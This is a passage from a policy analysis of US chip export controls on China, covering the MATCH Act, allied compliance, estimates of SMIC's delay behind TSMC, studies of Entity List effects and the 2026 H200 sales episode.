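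Amuse on X cites the suspended affiliates rule as an example of what a president can gain from controls that he is free to relax. The MATCH Act would take away much of that freedom. The House version's only waiver lasts at most 60 days and requires officials to certify that an ally is moving towards compliance, so Chinese retaliation would not qualify. Supporters may see this limit as an advantage, since Beijing would gain less by threatening the president. But if Beijing cut off minerals anyway, Trump would need Congress to change the law before he could offer to lift the new controls. Beijing could also retaliate against the Netherlands to try to split the allies.

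### If allies comply, resist or comply in part

If the Dutch and Japanese governments comply, Chinese factories will lose access to new immersion scanners, which would restrict new 28 nm factories first. The effect on advanced chips would depend more on maintenance, where the June amendment is stricter than talk of softened servicing suggests. ASML's engineers could visit SMIC under licence, and officials would not be instructed to refuse. But exports of spare parts would face a presumption of denial, because a spare part counts as an item for a covered factory. An engineer could therefore recalibrate an ageing scanner but might be unable to replace its laser.

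Washington can probably stop most sales of new scanners even if the Dutch resist, because ASML cannot easily replace Cymer's light sources, sells to American chipmakers and needs access to the US market. Repairs to machines that China already owns would be harder to police. A local engineer who fits a German or second-hand part inside a Chinese factory leaves few traces that American officials could find without Dutch help.

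The Dutch government seems most likely to comply in part, because it has repeatedly tightened its rules while objecting to American pressure. It might, for example, block sales of immersion scanners to SMIC but still allow sales to memory makers and 28 nm foundries. It could also adopt the required licensing rules and then approve most applications, as US officials did for SMIC's suppliers in 2020 and 2021.

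The House version is meant to prevent this. It requires allied rules to have "the same practical effect" as American ones, and requires Washington to restore its controls within 60 days of finding that an ally's licensing has become too lax. But US officials decide whether that has happened, and the June amendment lets them send their certifications to Congress confidentially. An administration that wanted a trade deal with China or the Netherlands could accept weak compliance without making its reasons public.

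The act would also expire after five years, at the end of 2031 if Trump signed it in December 2026. The Commerce Department could keep similar controls under its existing powers, but Congress would no longer require them. By then, Chinese companies may be starting to make immersion scanners good enough for 7 nm-class chips. If allies spent the first year or two arguing over compliance, much of the period when China most needs foreign scanners would have passed.

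## How much delay the controls have caused

The MATCH Act would add to whatever delay the existing controls have already caused. Delay here means the date on which China reaches a capability under controls, minus the date on which it would have reached it without them:

delay = date with controls − date without controls

The delay is the gap between the date China reached a chipmaking capability and the date it would have reached it without the controls. Analysts can observe the first date once the capability appears in a product, but they have to infer the second from SMIC's earlier pace and its plans. Small changes in their assumptions can move that second date by years.

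The delay is also a net figure. Controls slow China by taking away machines, parts and expertise, but they may also speed it up by leading Beijing to spend more and Chinese factories to buy local tools. A three-year delay could mean that losing a scanner set SMIC back four years and the extra effort saved one, or that the loss set it back ten and the effort saved seven. The delay is negative if the controls have sped China up overall.

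### The gap with TSMC

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| Density of TSMC's N7 | 2018 | N+1, found in 2022; N+2, 2023 | 4–5 years |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | 2020 | N+3, 2025 | 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's N5 | 2020 | Not by early December 2026 | More than 6 years |

For phones, five years is the fairer figure for the gap at N7, because N+2 was the first of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes to produce a complete phone processor. The gap would be only three years if measured from July 2021, when SMIC's mining customer said production on N+1 began.

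TSMC has since introduced 3 nm and 2 nm processes. SMIC is therefore three generations behind, counting 5 nm, which agrees with McGuire's count.

Published estimates of China's lag in chips range from three years to more than ten, largely because they measure different things. Bloomberg's 2023 estimate of five years compared manufacturing processes. Bernstein's 2026 estimate of three years compares Huawei's phone chips with Apple's, so good design by Huawei narrows the gap. A Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times put China "at least 10 years behind the U.S. in making the best chips" but gave no basis for the figure. ASML's chief executive gave an estimate of 10 to 15 years for lithography machines.

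Some of the longer figures are also estimates of how long China will take to catch up, rather than how far behind it is now. Experts cited in Aaj News' *China narrows gap in global chip race despite US export curbs* (2026) warned that China might need a decade or more to close the gap. That could be true even if China is six years behind. If SMIC needed two years to repeat each year of TSMC's progress since 2020, it would take 12 years to reach TSMC's 2026 level, and TSMC would have advanced further by then.

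SMIC was already four years behind before the controls, so none of these gaps measures the delay the controls caused. A gap can also shrink if the leading companies slow down, which critics fear the controls will cause, but there is little sign of that so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that companies affected by the 2022 controls increased their research spending by 68 percent, compared with 27 percent at similar companies. The AI boom may explain much of the difference, since the controls covered the products that were selling best.

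### When SMIC might have made 5 nm-class chips with EUV

SMIC ordered an EUV scanner in April 2018. CDRinfo's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System* (2018) expected delivery by early 2019. A later CDRinfo report, also based on Nikkei, said that delivery had been due at the end of 2019 and installation by mid-2020. (eeNews Europe dates the order to April 2019, which must be wrong, because the press had reported it a year earlier.)

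ASML never delivered the scanner. Alper reports in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* that ASML's export licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and that the Dutch government did not grant a new one within the eight weeks it normally takes to consider a renewal. SCMP's *US-China tech war* reported that ASML was still waiting for a licence in March 2021, while SMIC had just renewed an agreement to buy ASML's DUV scanners in volume.

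Estimating what SMIC would have done with EUV requires several assumptions:

- The Dutch renew the licence, SMIC installs its first scanner by mid-2020, and ASML sells it as many more as it needs.
- American, Japanese and Dutch companies keep supplying everything else, including engineers.
- Beijing or SMIC's customers pay for a 5 nm line, even though TSMC already offers a better one.
- "5 nm-class" means roughly the density of TSMC's N5, in a product on sale but not necessarily in large numbers.

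| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | TSMC's N5 in 2020, plus SMIC's usual four years | 2024 |
| SMIC's own pace | 14 nm in 2019, plus two generations at two to four years each | 2023–2027 |
| Learning to use EUV | First scanner in mid-2020, plus three to five years | 2023–2025 |

The second method takes its slow rate from SMIC's move from 28 nm to 14 nm, which took four years, and its fast rate from the move from 14 nm to N+1, which took about two. The three to five years in the third method are a guess. The industry took 13 years to get from ASML's first demonstration tools to chips on sale, but much of that time was spent making the scanner work. SMIC would have received a working scanner and, reportedly, help from European laboratories, though it would still have had to learn to use new masks and photoresists.

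The midpoints of the three results are 2024, 2025 and 2024, so 2024–2025 is a reasonable central estimate, though 2023–2027 better reflects the uncertainty. The third assumption is the weakest. Without the US rules of 2020, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC. SMIC would then have had better machines but no obvious buyer for its most advanced chips. That could have pushed the date past 2027.

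SMIC's actual date for 5 nm-class chips is also unknown. N+3 reached the market about two years after N+2, and Ahmad and Wagner expect their theoretical N+4, which would match N5's density, to take longer. If N+4 comes two to three years after N+3, it will appear between late 2027 and late 2028, a delay of about two to five years compared with the central estimate. If SMIC never produces N+4 and has to wait for Chinese EUV scanners, the delay will be much longer.

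The constant-gap method gives 2022 as the expected date for SMIC's 7 nm-class chips. SMIC was making simple ones in 2021 and phone processors in 2023, so the controls seem to have delayed it by a year at most. Observers at the time expected a much longer delay. eeNews Europe wrote in 2019 that SMIC needed EUV to reach 7 nm, which turned out to be wrong. The estimate for 5 nm could also be wrong if SMIC again gets more out of its DUV scanners than outsiders expect.

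### What China was doing before the controls

Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014. A year later it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that included a 70 percent target for domestic chips. Neither can be a response to the controls, which began in 2019.

It is harder to say when China's response began. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the decisive moment for China's leaders was April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American technology. CSIS thinks China's reaction to the October 2022 controls looked muted because the real reaction had been under way for years. Counting only what changed after 2022 will therefore show little of the extra effort China has made since 2018.

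The growth of the chip funds loosely fits the earlier date. The 2019 fund was about a third larger than the first, and the 2024 fund was nearly two-thirds larger than the 2019 one. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway as the industry got bigger.

The clearest changes are in China's spending and in who buys its chips. In its paper on the limits of chip controls, CSIS says that Beijing had concentrated on building factories because it assumed Western technology would stay available, and now spends heavily on research too. Chinese companies have also bought more Chinese chips since 2022, and foreign sales have fallen. But CSIS found this mostly in older chips, and China's capacity to make those had been growing faster than world demand since 2014. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) describes a longstanding effort that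 accelerated after 2019. That seems right, but the paper gives no figure for the acceleration.

### What studies of Chinese companies found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of export controls by comparing Chinese companies that the controls affected with similar companies that they did not affect. The best natural comparison comes from a rule that US officials drafted in 2006 to restrict 77 categories of goods that China's military might use. They dropped 18 of the categories after a review, and the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

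Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected companies then increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers to these companies more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods.

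This is good evidence that controls can increase effort. It doesn't show that the effort made up for the lost imports, because patents and research budgets don't show when a company got a working substitute. Officials also chose which goods to drop partly on military grounds, so the two groups of goods already differed. And many industrial products are far easier to replace than an immersion scanner.

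Studies of the Entity List are closer to the present controls, but they disagree.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Companies listed in 2013–2019, matched with unlisted ones with similar patent records | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed companies matched with unlisted ones, 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending or intensity |
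| Hu and colleagues | Manufacturers on the stock market, before and after Entity List restrictions | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| Yu and colleagues | Companies on the stock market, 2010–2017 | Innovation hurt at first; more in-house research in the long run |

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), traces the whole decline in patents to companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies with many patents of their own suffered less. This suggests that listing a company hurts it partly by cutting it off from foreign experts, which agrees with what CSIS's sources said about foreign advice to SMIC.

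The 16.58 percent increase in research intensity reported in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) could hide a cut in Chinese companies' research spending. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise because sales fall. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied 149 companies on the Entity List and found that revenue fell by 35 percent in the first year after listing. If a company's sales fell that much and its research budget stayed the same, its intensity would rise by 54 percent, so a rise of only 16.58 percent would mean it had cut the budget. The two studies used different samples, so this is only a possibility, but it would help reconcile the increase with *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which found no increase in spending.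 Hu and colleagues also attribute part of the rise to government subsidies.

*Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, offers timing as another explanation for the disagreement. It finds that controls first reduce the quality of imported inputs and squeeze research budgets, and only later push companies to do more of their own research. A study that stops after two or three years would therefore mostly measure the damage.

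Averages are also a poor guide to the companies that matter most here. Albertson and colleagues found that over five years listing cut revenue by an average of 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, without making companies less solvent. But SMIC, which has been on the list since 2020, had record revenue in 2026. The study also leaves out companies that stopped reporting their finances, and it does not cover innovation or the controls on particular chips and machines.

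The studies agree more about suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, used records of who supplies whom and found that restricted Chinese companies took on new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States. Their former American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that shares in the Chinese suppliers of newly restricted companies rose 3.48 percent more than expected, while shares in their American suppliers did 2.93 percent worse. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply the restricted fields.

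Chinese toolmakers supply SMIC, so these findings support the claim that controls create captive customers. They also suggest that the same controls can slow a chipmaker while helping its suppliers. Both, however, have less foreign knowledge to draw on. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40 percent in restricted fields compared with others.

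### What happened when Washington allowed the H200

Nvidia's H200 chip provides a rough test of the claim that selling chips to China weakens the country's drive to make its own. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass testing in the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff.

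Beijing then restricted the chips itself. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter, says Chinese customs officers were told that month to block them, but gives no source. Later reports also describe Chinese restrictions. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, but wanted them to use Chinese processors to run finished models. The first deliveries came in August, under individual import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

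By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* noted that the company did not explain why.

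The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile would equal roughly two-thirds of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output. If the figure is right, Beijing's own restrictions caused a good part of China's shortage of computing power that year, and the shortage was not entirely an effect of US controls.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow. If Beijing had not intervened, these companies would probably have kept buying American chips, as Huang argues. Beijing's intervention is the main weakness in his case for sales.

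Bresnick had described this policy in June as a "portfolio approach", in which China imports advanced chips where it needs them while paying for substitutes. On this view, renewed supply doesn't weaken the drive for self-reliance.

The episode is less informative about the past. Beijing refused the chips after seven years of controls, and it might have accepted the same chips in 2018. Its refusal is therefore consistent with both the view that China would have sought self-reliance in chips anyway and the view that the controls led it to do so. Because most of the chips never reached their buyers, the episode shows only that permission to sell did not soften Beijing's policy within a year. It does not show what would happen if Chinese developers could buy American chips freely for a decade.

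### Estimates for chips, volume and tools

| Capability | Date with controls | Estimated date without them | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class chips | 2021–2023 | 2022 | Between one year early and one year late |
| 5 nm-class chips | Late 2027 to late 2028, if N+4 works | 2024–2025 | About 2–5 years |
| 100,000 advanced wafers a month | 2027–2028, if China meets its target | 2024 or later | Up to about 4 years |
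| Chinese companies' share of tool sales in China reaching 17–18% | 2023 | 2026 | About 2–3 years early |

The volume estimate starts from TSMC, which built enough 7 nm capacity to make more than 100,000 wafers a month. If TSMC reached that level in about 2020 and SMIC had followed four years later, SMIC would have reached it in 2024. Nikkei's sources said China aims to get there in 2027 or early 2028, up from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, and the delay will be longer if it misses that target.

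But the figure could also be much too high. Without the controls, Huawei and other Chinese designers could have kept using TSMC, and SMIC, with fewer customers, might never have built so much capacity. China would then have had many more advanced chips but made fewer of them itself. The controls have clearly reduced the number of advanced chips China can get, but their effect on the number it can make is less certain.

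SMIC has produced more without EUV than Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted in January 2024. He said it could not advance further and still make chips at a commercially meaningful volume (Fortune, 2024). SMIC has since used its N+3 process for Huawei's flagship phones and for a planned 750,000 AI chips.

The estimate for tools uses Bernstein's figures, which put Chinese companies' share of sales at about 9 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2026. It assumes that the share rose steadily and would have risen half as fast without the controls. In that case it would have reached 17.5 percent in 2026, a level it actually passed in 2023. The choice of half is arbitrary. If the controls caused none of the rise, they saved Chinese toolmakers no time, and if they caused nearly all of it, they saved them almost five years. The studies of suppliers suggest that the controls likely sped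 up the rise to some extent, although the US ban on parts for Chinese toolmakers has the opposite effect.

That estimate mostly reflects etching, deposition and cleaning machines. The controls have probably sped up China's work on immersion scanners too, because SMIC would have had little reason to test a Chinese machine while it could count on ASML. Reuters reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were all due to receive Chinese scanners in 2026. Nobody can credibly estimate the time saved, because SMEE had been missing its own deadlines for years before the controls began. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen is an even clearer response to a ban, but it has not yet made a working chip, so there is no date to compare.
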